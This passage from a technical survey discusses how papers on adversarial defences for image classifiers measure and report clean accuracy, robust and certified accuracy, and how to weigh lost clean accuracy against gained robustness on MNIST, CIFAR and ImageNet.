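Variation on just 100 of MNIST's 10,000 test images can produce a spread close to the one Le and Cao measured. If each of those images is classified correctly in half of all runs, independently of the others, and the rest never change, the standard deviation is five images, or 0.05 percentage points.

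Averaging several runs reduces run-to-run noise but leaves the uncertainty from using one set of test images. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measures these two sources of uncertainty separately for language models. In one paired comparison, averaging each model's answers over five saved versions raised the z-score for the difference between the models from 1.7 to 3.5.

Jordan found real differences in quality between runs when training was short or unstable. In one set of three MNIST runs in *QShield*, one network gave every image the same label. The mean accuracy was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 51.4 points, and that mean is far from the accuracy of any single run. Listing the accuracy of every run avoids this problem.

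Measured accuracy also depends on when training stops. An, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, trained 30 networks of each design and measured test accuracy after each pass through the training images. Between passes 50 and 150, the accuracy of a typical network of their best design ranged from 99.59% to 99.77%, with an average of 99.69%. Choosing the pass with the highest test accuracy therefore adds about 0.07 points. If researchers do this for the baseline but not for the defended network, the comparison will include a drop in clean accuracy that the defence didn't cause.

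### A result that did not reproduce

A discrepancy in *QShield* is too large for any of these explanations. Its benchmark gives an ordinary convolutional network 99.15% clean accuracy on MNIST, but the network scored 97.89% when the researchers tested it again on the full test set.

The benchmark had used 8,920 of the 10,000 test images, chosen at random so that each digit appeared equally often. Nobody had recorded the seed, so the exact selection was lost. The researchers drew 1,000 new subsets in the same way to see whether a lucky selection could explain the higher score. The network scored between 97.83% and 98.03% on 95% of the new subsets.

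Luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The network made 211 errors on the full test set, and a score of 99.15% on the subset means about 76 errors. The other 135 would all have to be among the 1,080 images left out, where we would expect about 23 if they had been chosen at random.

The paper concludes that several of its benchmark accuracies on MNIST and OrganAMNIST lie outside the range that random selection produces, but it does not name a cause. Its checklist for future evaluations includes confirming that models reproduce their clean accuracy in every evaluation being compared, since inconsistent measurements can hide or create effects.

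The discrepancy changes the sign of γ. The four hybrid networks were less accurate than the ordinary network in the benchmark, but 0.19 to 1.22 points more accurate on the full test set. Retraining suggests that neither result reflects a consistent difference, since over five seeds the ordinary network averaged 99.1% and the main hybrid 99.0%.

### Mislabelled test images

Some of the remaining errors on MNIST are due to wrong labels in the test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a trained network to flag 100 test images whose labels looked doubtful, then showed each image to five people. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

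People checked 100 of the test images and confirmed 15 label errors, or 0.15% of the test set. For ten of these 15 images, most people chose the digit that the network had suggested. For three, most saw neither the suggested digit nor the labelled one, and for two there was no majority. The true number of errors could be higher, because nobody checked the other 9,900 images.

Most people did not accept the official label on 15 test images, which is more images than the net loss from the 1-bit filter. A classifier that gave different labels to all 15 and classified every other digit correctly would score 99.85%. The best ensemble that An and colleagues report scored 99.91%, with nine errors, so it must have matched the official label on at least six of the 15. Near this ceiling, a higher score may come from matching faulty labels rather than from recognising digits better.

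Label errors have less effect on a comparison if both classifiers give the same answers on the doubtful images. But if a defence changes the answer on one of them from the official label to the digit that people see, this improvement lowers its measured accuracy. When the drop in clean accuracy amounts to ten or twenty images, researchers can look at them all.

### Percentage points and error rates

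A real difference can look small or large depending on how a paper reports it. The 3×3 median filter lowered clean accuracy from 99.43% to 98.95%, a loss of less than half a percentage point, but this raised the number of errors from 57 to 105, an increase of 84%. Someone using the classifier to read forms would have to correct nearly twice as many digits, although it would still read about 99% of digits correctly.

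The relative figure is less stable because it depends on a small number of baseline errors. If the two error counts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 84% increase runs from about 33% to 154%. The paired counts would narrow this interval. If the baseline made only nine errors, nine more would double the error rate but lower accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Readers can work out both figures if a paper gives the number of errors before and after the defence.

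### Smaller samples under attack

Strong attacks are slow, so researchers often measure clean accuracy on all 10,000 images but accuracy under attack on far fewer. The standard error is also largest at an accuracy of 50%, which makes the second figure much less precise:

| Images tested | Standard error at 99.43% | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 points | 5.0 points |
| 500 | 0.34 points | 2.2 points |
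| 1,000 | 0.24 points | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.075 points | 0.5 points |

The feature-squeezing experiment attacked 100 images, so an accuracy of 50% under one of its attacks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%. All ten attacks used the same 100 images, so averaging over them does not give a sample of 1,000. The difference between the two median filters' mean accuracies, 48.10% and 55.30%, may therefore be due to chance, although a paired comparison could be more precise.

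The formula is unreliable at 0% and 100%, where it gives a standard error of zero. If a classifier resists an attack on all 100 images, its true accuracy under that attack could still be as low as 97%, since a 97%-accurate classifier would get all 100 right about 5% of the time.

Accuracy under attack can also vary much more between training runs than clean accuracy does. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained 30 MNIST networks on single-step attacks and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Mean accuracy under attack was 70.05%, with a standard deviation of 7.29 points. They report a standard deviation of only 0.01 points for clean accuracy, equivalent to one test image, which seems too small to be right.

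Le and Cao found an even larger contrast with provable robustness. For each of their ten networks, they counted how many of the first 100 test images a program could prove safe from any change of up to ε = 0.007. The average was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, about 500 times that of clean accuracy. These networks had no adversarial training, and the budget is tiny by MNIST standards, so the spread may be different for defended networks. But near-identical clean accuracy evidently does not guarantee similar robustness, even between networks that differ only in their seed.

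## How are the two figures reported together, and what is left out?

Papers on defences usually report clean accuracy and robust accuracy side by side, but many omit the undefended baseline, so readers cannot calculate the clean-accuracy cost. Some also omit clean accuracy. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues class omitting clean accuracy as a severe flaw, meaning one that can invalidate a claim of robustness.

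Readers need figures for both clean accuracy and robustness to judge whether a defence is worth using. A defence that makes a classifier much worse at its ordinary task may be useless. Where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much. An error on an attacked image can also matter more or less than an ordinary error, depending on the application.

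Robust accuracy can't stand in for clean accuracy, since a robust accuracy of 89% is compatible with a clean accuracy of 90% or 99%.

Carlini and colleagues warn against applying the checklist mechanically. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues' network, do not satisfy them all.

### Defences that refuse to answer

The checklist includes reporting a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for any defence that can abstain. Such a defence typically gives each image a suspicion score and rejects images that score above a threshold. The curve plots the share of attacked images rejected against the share of ordinary images rejected, with one point for each threshold.

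Suppose a classifier labels 99% of ordinary images correctly before any rejections. These invented figures give three points on its curve:

| Threshold | Ordinary images rejected | Attacked images rejected | Lowest possible clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 55% | 98.8% |
| 0.7 | 1.0% | 80% | 98.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 95% | 95.0% |

The last column assumes that the classifier would have labelled every rejected ordinary image correctly. A paper that gave only the 95% detection rate would leave out a loss of up to four points in clean accuracy. The curve also lets readers compare two detectors fairly, at the same false-alarm rate. Carlini and colleagues add that in some settings a classifier is allowed to reject attacked images but must still label ordinary noisy ones, which a test on clean digits would not check.

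A ROC curve is valid only for the attack used to produce it. Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector that tested whether random noise changed an image's label and how far the image was from the nearest adversarial example. They built images that passed both tests. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these images reduced accuracy to below 1%, and the detector caught none of them.

### Tables and curves

The most common format is a table with one column for clean accuracy and one or more for accuracy under attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* has a good recent example, for three networks of the same design tested on all 10,000 Fashion-MNIST test images:

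| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The first row is a true undefended baseline, so γ is 5.59 points for one defended network and 7.18 for the other. The second attack column matters because the defended networks are 2.28 points apart at ε = 0.1 but almost 60 points apart at ε = 0.2. The experiments used three seeds, but the table gives one figure per network and no spread.

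If a table reports accuracy separately for each attack, even the lowest figure can overstate robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels every clean image correctly, but one attack fools it on 10% of the images and a second attack fools it on a different 10%. Its accuracy is 90% under each attack, but it labels only 80% of the images correctly under both. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every attack.

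They also ask for a plot of accuracy against ε. If the plot starts at ε = 0, its left end shows clean accuracy and the rest shows how quickly accuracy falls. The curves for the two defended Fashion-MNIST networks would cross, since the one trained at ε = 0.1 is more accurate than the other at ε = 0 but less accurate at ε = 0.1. An attack that finds the smallest successful change to each image gives the whole curve in one run. PGD needs a separate run for each budget, or a search for the smallest successful budget on each image.

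The curve can also expose a faulty attack. Accuracy should never rise as ε grows, and at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet one ensemble of two-way classifiers had a published accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the original attack was failing. At ε = 0.031, their own attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy from the published 57% to 5%.

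### RobustBench

RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the best-known leaderboard, applies the same test to many defences. Each entry lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy, the network's design and whether training used extra data. Croce and colleagues ran the attacks themselves instead of relying on published results.

The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images the network still classifies correctly. Two are versions of PGD, one looks for the smallest successful change, and the last, Square Attack, needs no gradients. The final figure is the share of images still classified correctly after all four. If another attack lowers that figure further, the leaderboard shows that result as well. For one network, AutoAttack gave 18.50%, but running Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced this to 7.40%.

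RobustBench has tracks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but none for MNIST. It also excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly, or run a search on each image. Standard attacks often fail on such classifiers even when they are not robust. Even if RobustBench added MNIST, these rules would exclude many of the input transformations tested on that dataset, including the 1-bit filter, random transformations with voting, and Defense-GAN.

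### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Work on provable robustness adds a third figure. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a program, called a verifier, proves that no change within the budget can alter the label. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so r lies between two measured figures:

certified accuracy ≤ r ≤ accuracy under attack

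Interval bound propagation is a simple way to get such a proof. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take, from x − ε to x + ε, and calculates the range of possible outputs for each layer in turn. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, a range with centre c and half-width h becomes one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|h. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the correct digit is above the highest possible score for every other digit.

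The ranges are often much too wide. Suppose two units both pass on the same pixel value, 0.5 ± 0.3, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two ranges as independent and gives 0 ± 0.6. Certified training therefore favours networks whose ranges stay narrow, which can lower clean accuracy.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give all three figures for MNIST. They first train a "teacher" network adversarially. A second network of the same design, the "student", then minimises

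(1 − w) · D + w · B

D measures how far the student's probabilities on an attacked image differ from the teacher's on the original. B is the worst loss the ranges allow, and w sets the balance between D and B. A stronger verifier, which splits difficult cases into smaller ones, then checks the trained student.

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
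| ε = 0.1 | Teacher | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| ε = 0.1 | Student | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| ε = 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| ε = 0.3 | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |

The student's robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 must lie between 93.98% and 94.64%, which leaves 66 images undecided. At ε = 0.1, only two are undecided. These bounds are far more precise than accuracy under attack alone. But the certificate still treats the original label as correct, even though people no longer see that digit in some of the images an attacker can make at ε = 0.3.

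The teacher's "about 0%" is much less certain, because it means only that the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds. A verifier that could prove robustness for a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten images in a random sample about 6% of the time. The failures also don't show that the teacher is easy to fool, since it has 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack.

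Certified accuracy can depend heavily on the verifier. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, applied three verifiers to one MNIST network at ε = 0.1. The weakest certified 12.31% of images, the next 52.31% and the strongest 86.15%. The strongest took about five and a half hours per image and the middle one 19 seconds. The network classified 90.00% of images correctly under a PGD attack, so its robust accuracy is between 86.15% and 90.00%. A paper using only the weakest verifier would have reported a range almost 78 points wide.

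Training can also make a network easier for a particular verifier to certify. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that one verifier certified 42% of MNIST images for one network and 88% for another whose training suited that verifier. A higher certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network is more robust, unless both networks have also been tested with strong attacks or a verifier that suits them.

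Some papers plot certified accuracy against the size of the change to the image, as others do for accuracy under attack. The value at zero is again clean accuracy, with refusals to classify counted as errors. In Sadig and colleagues' MNIST results with medium noise, certified accuracy falls from 96% at zero to 77% at an ℓ2 size of 1 for one smoothed network, and from 97% to 84% for the SWEEN ensemble, so the gap between them grows from one point to seven.

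### VanillaBench

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, tries to supply the missing baselines for RobustBench. It subtracts the clean accuracy of an undefended, or "vanilla", model from that of each of 186 robust models. If the vanilla model is a true undefended baseline, the difference is −γ.

The choice of reference matters, so *VanillaBench* uses several. From Papers with Code, a public collection of published results, it takes the best model, the median model and the median of the top ten, with and without models that used extra training data. It also uses the best model available by the year each robust model appeared, and looks for the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design.

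The best available model shows how much accuracy someone gives up by choosing a robust classifier over any other. A reference with the same design comes closer to isolating the effect of the defence. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points:

| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched design | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
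| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

The mean gaps to a matched design range from −3.5 to −17.5 points. The gaps to the best model by year are almost the same as the gaps to the best model overall, mainly because the CIFAR records date from 2019 and 2020.

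*VanillaBench* found a reference for 184 of the models, but 94 of those references are related designs rather than exact matches. For example, it compares 70-layer robust networks with an ordinary one that has 40 layers and half the width. A larger ordinary network might well be more accurate, so these comparisons could understate the loss of clean accuracy. The most robust model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 track appears to beat its reference by 0.17 points, which may only reflect this mismatch.

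The CIFAR-100 gap, by contrast, is probably too large. The most robust model there has 75.13% clean accuracy and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is exactly the accuracy *VanillaBench* gives for the 40-layer network on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The gap would be 5.62 points if the reference were the 80.75% that *VanillaBench* gives for another related network on CIFAR-100. If other approximate matches contain the same mistake, the mean of −17.47 overstates the loss in accuracy. The mean of −13.96 for the exact matches is more trustworthy, although it covers only ten models.

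Some captions also contradict the tables. One gives the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model as 64% or less, while the tables give a mean of 87.49%. The ImageNet captions give a range of 50% to 84% for the robust models and 93.58% for the undefended reference. The tables imply a range of 52.92% to 81.48% and give 91.00% for the best undefended model. The main text agrees with the tables, so the tables are the better source.

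A reference model with exactly the same design as the robust model is still not quite an undefended baseline, because the two may have been trained differently. The reference accuracies come from published papers and model collections. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models in the ℓ∞ tracks used extra training data, which can raise clean accuracy and hide part of the loss caused by the defence. The only remedy is to retrain each network without its defence, which *VanillaBench* leaves to future work.

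These problems affect the size of the gaps more than their direction. No robust model exceeds its matched reference by more than 0.40 points, and every one falls short of the best undefended model. *VanillaBench* supports the case for reporting baselines, but its newest model dates from 2024, and it has no MNIST track, so it can't show how much accuracy a defence loses on MNIST.

### What papers leave out

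Maleki and colleagues' main MNIST results show why a baseline is necessary. They trained one small convolutional design in four ways for certified robustness and tested the networks on 300 images. Clean accuracy was 99.00%, 98.00%, 97.67% and 82.00%. The design can't explain the 82.00%, since it did much better with the other three methods. But they list no result for ordinary training, so γ is unknown for all four networks, and for the best one it could be slightly above or below zero. Their comparison of the three verifiers omits clean accuracy, so readers can't tell how many of the images that fail under PGD were misclassified before the attack.

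Using a baseline with a different design can be as misleading as giving no baseline. On *VanillaBench*'s ImageNet track, defended models have a mean clean accuracy 17.88 points below that of the best undefended model, but only 8.52 points below that of undefended networks of the same design. More than half of the larger gap therefore comes from comparing different networks.

Some papers leave out images that are misclassified without an attack. *ATHENA* left out those that the undefended network got wrong. Leaving out each network's own mistakes raises its reported robust accuracy, as the Fashion-MNIST networks show. At ε = 0.1, the two defended networks have robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26% on all images, and 84.8% and 89.1% on the images that each labels correctly without an attack. The second network, which is less accurate on clean images, gains more.

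Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only the images that the classifier first labels correctly, but they avoid this problem by dividing the number still labelled correctly after the attack by the size of the whole test set. Leaving out the misclassified images also prevents an attack from raising the score by accidentally correcting a mistake.

Clean and attacked accuracy sometimes come from different samples. The feature-squeezing experiment measured clean accuracy on all 10,000 images but attacked accuracy on only 100. The two figures can also come from different settings of the same defence. Kou and colleagues tuned their random transformations separately for each attack, so pairing the best clean accuracy with the best result under FGSM would describe a defence that nobody tested.

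Maleki and colleagues' table may contain a similar problem. It lists separate networks trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, yet each of the four training methods has the same clean accuracy at both. Four exact matches would be a surprising coincidence, and the table includes no explanation. The clean figures for one set of networks may have been reused for the other, in which case half of the pairs combine clean and robust accuracy from two different networks.

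Results can also leave out refusals, as *ATHENA* left out false alarms in its figure for its ensemble with a detector. A complete report would divide both the ordinary and the attacked images into those classified correctly, those classified wrongly and those refused.

The most serious omission is a test against an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. Tramèr and colleagues examined an input transformation that keeps only the strongest wave patterns in an image and whose designers had not run such a test. An attack that included the transformation succeeded by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network, so the defence gave essentially no protection against it.

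An attack may also stop too early. Pang and colleagues tested their diverse ensemble with ten small steps of several similar attacks. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages on CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.01:

| Attack | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with the original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A further attack on the survivors | 0% |

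None of these changes affects clean accuracy, so a paper can report γ correctly and still greatly overstate the defence's robustness. Carlini and colleagues advise that later papers cite the lowest accuracy measured under any valid attack. For example, if a defence was first reported at 99% and a better attack reduced this to 80%, they would cite 80%.

### A model results row

A complete MNIST result needs little space. All the numbers in this example are invented:

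| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Clean images refused | γ | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | Attacked images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 99.38% | – | – | 0.00% | – |
| Same network with defence | 99.02% | 0.31% | 0.36 points | 87.14% | 4.12% |

The accompanying note, also with invented numbers, could read:

> Both networks have the same design and were trained on the same 55,000 images for the same number of passes. All percentages in the table are shares of the full set of 10,000 test images. With the defence, 52 images became newly wrong or refused and 16 became newly right, so γ is 0.36 ± 0.16 points at 95% confidence. The table shows the first of five training runs of each network, over which γ ranged from 0.27 to 0.45 points. The attacks were PGD, with 1,000 steps and 20 random restarts, and Square Attack, both with full access to the defence, including its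 rule for refusing images. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if it kept its correct label under both attacks. The defended network labelled 9,902 unaltered images correctly. Under attack, 8,714 of these kept their correct label, 412 were refused and 776 received a wrong label, so α is 7.84%. The other 98 images count as failures. Counting the 412 refusals as successes would raise robust accuracy from 87.14% to 91.26%. The threshold for refusing an image was set on 5,000 separate training images and was the same in every test. There is no certified accuracy, so 87.14% is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The code and both trained networks are public.

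## How should a loss of clean accuracy be weighed against a gain in robustness?

A defence that lowers clean accuracy is worth using only if attacks are common enough or harmful enough. On recent MNIST figures, adversarial training raises overall accuracy once attackers alter about 0.7% of the images. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, attackers would have to alter about 15%.

### The measure δ

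Mahmood and colleagues combine the clean-accuracy cost, γ, and the attack success rate, α, in one number. It is the drop from the undefended baseline's clean accuracy, p, to the defended classifier's accuracy under attack:

δ = p − (p − γ)(1 − α) = γ + (p − γ)α

If p is 99.4%, γ is 0.4 points and α is 10%, then δ is 0.4 + 9.9 = 10.3 points. For a classifier that never abstains, (p − γ)(1 − α) is the robust accuracy r, so δ is p − r. If p is the same for every defence, ranking defences by δ gives the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy. Clean accuracy has no separate influence, because a larger γ does not raise δ if α falls enough to offset it.

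Three versions of BUZz, the defence that abstains when its networks disagree or are unsure, show the effect on CIFAR-10, where p was 93%:

| Version | γ (points) | α | δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four networks | 12 | 14% | 23 |
| One network with a confidence threshold of 0.99 | 14 | 11% | 23 |
| Eight networks | 17 | 7% | 22 |

The values of δ are almost equal, but the four-network version correctly labels 5% more of all unaltered images than the eight-network version. Mahmood and colleagues therefore report δ together with p_d. When two defences have a similar δ, they suggest choosing the one with the smaller γ or the smaller α. A small α has the advantage that an attacker controls fewer of the errors.

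*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020), a later study of nine defences, instead measures each defence's improvement over an undefended network. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% against attackers who could not see the network's weights. If improvement is measured as r − r0, where r0 is the undefended network's robust accuracy, it ranks defences in the same order as p − r and also leaves out γ.

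For a classifier that can abstain, δ depends heavily on how refusals count. Mahmood and colleagues treat a refusal as a success on an attacked image and as an error on an unaltered one. Suppose p is 99% and a defended classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 unaltered images correctly. Under attack, it labels 3,800 of these correctly, refuses 4,750 and mislabels 950. By their rule, α is 10% and δ is 13.5 points. If refusals under attack count as failures instead, robust accuracy is 38% and the drop is 61 points. The 13.5-point figure is reasonable if a clerk reads every refused digit, but not if the system has to act at once or if blocking it is enough for an attacker.

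### Expected accuracy and the break-even share

The cost γ is the loss of accuracy when attackers alter no images, and δ is the loss when they alter all of them. Most uses lie somewhere in between. If attackers alter a share q of the images, the expected accuracies are

defended: (1 − q)·p_d + q·r

undefended: (1 − q)·p + q·r0

The defence loses (1 − q)γ on ordinary images and gains q(r − r0) on attacked ones. Setting these equal gives the break-even share:

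q* = γ / (γ + r − r0)

Above q*, the defended classifier is more accurate overall. Below it, the undefended one is.

The 2026 results in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* allow the same calculation on four datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under 50 steps of PGD:

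| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.36% / 0.29% | 98.71% / 93.86% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.46% / 0.00% | 73.87% / 36.09% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.46% / 0.00% | 43.54% / 14.21% | 51% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 44.53% / 0.00% | 37.18% / 8.81% | 45% |

On MNIST, q* is 0.65 / (0.65 + 93.57), or about one image in 145. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' stronger networks had clean accuracies of 95.2% without the defence and 87.3% with it, and the defended network was 45.8% accurate under attack. If r0 is taken as 0, q* is 7.9 / (7.9 + 45.8), or about one image in seven.

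The same attack rate can therefore lead to opposite choices on different datasets. If attackers alter 1% of images, adversarial training raises expected accuracy on MNIST from 98.37% to 98.66%, but lowers it on CIFAR-10 from 94.25% to 86.89%. The defence looks better on MNIST because it loses about a twelfth as much clean accuracy there as on CIFAR-10 and gains about twice as much robustness. A defence that is clearly worthwhile on MNIST may be a poor choice for photographs unless attacks are very frequent.

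Even on MNIST, the break-even share q* depends on the details of training. Published losses of clean accuracy from adversarial training at ε = 0.3 range from 0.02 to 1.94 points. If the undefended networks score close to 0% under attack, q* is about 0.02% for the smallest loss and 2% for the largest.

If r0 is already near zero, a stronger attack raises q* by lowering r. If a new attack reduced the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% to 30%, q* would rise from 15% to 21%. The same 15.8-point drop on MNIST would raise q* only from 0.69% to 0.83%. If the attack reduced the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 0%, q* would be 100%, and the defence would never improve expected accuracy. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so a published q* is usually too low.

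The formula also assumes that real attackers are as capable as the evaluator. Weaker attackers would fool the undefended network less often, so the defence would gain less and q* would be higher. The share q may also rise above its current value, because an undefended classifier that fails almost every time it is attacked could attract more attacks.

### When some errors cost more

Expected accuracy treats all errors alike. Suppose instead that an error on an attacked image does k times as much harm as an ordinary error. The gain under attack then counts k times, and the break-even share becomes

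q* = γ / (γ + k(r − r0))

A service might use a classifier to block forbidden photographs. An ordinary error causes a complaint, while a successful attack lets through a forbidden picture, which the service considers 20 times as bad. With Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures, q* falls from 15% to 7.9 / (7.9 + 20 × 45.8), or 0.9%. If attacked errors were only a tenth as harmful as ordinary ones, q* would be 63%. Users with only rough estimates of how often attacks occur and how much harm they do can still check whether the preferable classifier changes over the plausible range.

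### Sums and harmonic means

Adding clean and robust accuracy gives a simple score, but the sum is twice the expected accuracy at q = 50%, so using it amounts to assuming that attackers alter half of all images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' defended network scores 87.3 + 45.8 = 133.1 and the undefended one scores 95.2. This ranking is misleading for a service where attackers alter 1% of images, because the undefended network would be over 7 points more accurate.

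A weighted sum can correct this if the weights match the expected attack rate, q. Weighting clean accuracy by (1 − q) and robust accuracy by q gives the expected accuracy.

The harmonic mean of clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r is

H = 2cr / (c + r)

The harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy is low whenever either accuracy is low, so it penalises one-sided classifiers, but it can give absurd rankings when robust accuracy is near zero. The ordinary MNIST network, with 99.36% clean accuracy and 0.29% robust accuracy, has a harmonic mean of 0.6%. A program that calls every image a 1 cannot read digits at all, but its accuracy is about 11% with or without an attack, so its harmonic mean is also about 11%, almost 20 times the network's.

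The harmonic mean H also implicitly weights robust accuracy against clean accuracy. Differentiating H shows that a small gain in robust accuracy r raises it as much as a gain (c/r)² times as large in clean accuracy c. One point of robust accuracy therefore counts as much as 1.1 points of clean accuracy for the adversarially trained MNIST network, and as much as 3.6 points for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. This weight changes with the dataset, and it rises when a stronger attack lowers r, even if attacks have become no more common.

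*VanillaBench* reports the loss of clean accuracy beside robust accuracy instead of combining them into one score, because "any scalarization hides information". This is a sound way to publish results, but someone choosing a classifier still has to decide how much weight to give each figure. Expected accuracy at least makes that weighting explicit.

### Pareto comparison

A Pareto comparison does not require weights for clean accuracy and robustness. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one, so someone who cares only about these measures has no reason to choose the dominated one. In the 2026 CIFAR-10 test, the selective method attacks only the 30% of training images with the least stable outputs and dominates full adversarial training.

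On MNIST, the same comparison doesn't establish which method is better, because the selective method is 0.18 points more accurate than full adversarial training on clean images but 0.12 points less accurate under PGD.

Pareto comparison is still useful for shortening a list. The MNIST test covered ten training settings, and six of them are dominated by another. Expected accuracy can then choose among the remaining four:

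| Share of images attacked | Most accurate training method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4% | Ordinary | 99.36% | 0.29% |
| 0.4% to 15% | Informed data selection, 30% | 98.96% | 93.35% |
| 15% to 60% | Stability-based selection, 30% | 98.89% | 93.74% |
| Above 60% | Full adversarial | 98.71% | 93.86% |

Informed data selection is an older method that updates the network using the clean and attacked images with the highest loss. Only the first boundary in the table is reasonably firm. The other two depend on differences of 0.07 to 0.39 points, and the stability-based method's results had standard deviations of 0.09 points on clean images and 0.37 points under attack across three runs.

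Pareto comparison also ignores the size of a difference. A network that correctly classifies one more clean test image than another, but has robust accuracy 40 percentage points lower, is not dominated by it, although almost nobody would choose the less robust network.

### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

Some researchers try to improve the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness by combining an accurate network with a robust one. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this without retraining either network. Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack, and the method relies on this.

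The accurate network gives its first choice a probability of 1. The robust network spreads its probability over the labels. MixedNUTS then takes a weighted average, with weight w on the robust network and 1 − w on the accurate one, where w is at least one half. The robust network's first choice always wins if its lead over the second choice exceeds

(1 − w) / w

With w = 0.8, this threshold is 0.25. Suppose that, for an unaltered photograph of a dog, the robust network gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.40. "Cat" leads by only 0.05, so the accurate network's answer, "dog", wins by 0.52 to 0.36. Now suppose that an attack on a photograph of a cat makes the accurate network answer "truck". If the robust network gives "cat" 0.70 and "truck" 0.05, "cat" wins by 0.56 to 0.24.

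To make these cases easier to separate, Bai and colleagues transform the robust network's raw scores before converting them into probabilities. They put the scores on a standard scale, push low ones towards zero and raise the results to a power. This widens large leads and shrinks small ones. They choose the transformation's three parameters and the weight w by searching 512 combinations, which requires attacks on only about 1,000 images.

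The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, which Bai and colleagues adapted to MixedNUTS:

| Dataset | Accurate network | Robust network | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0.00% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0.00% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0.00% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

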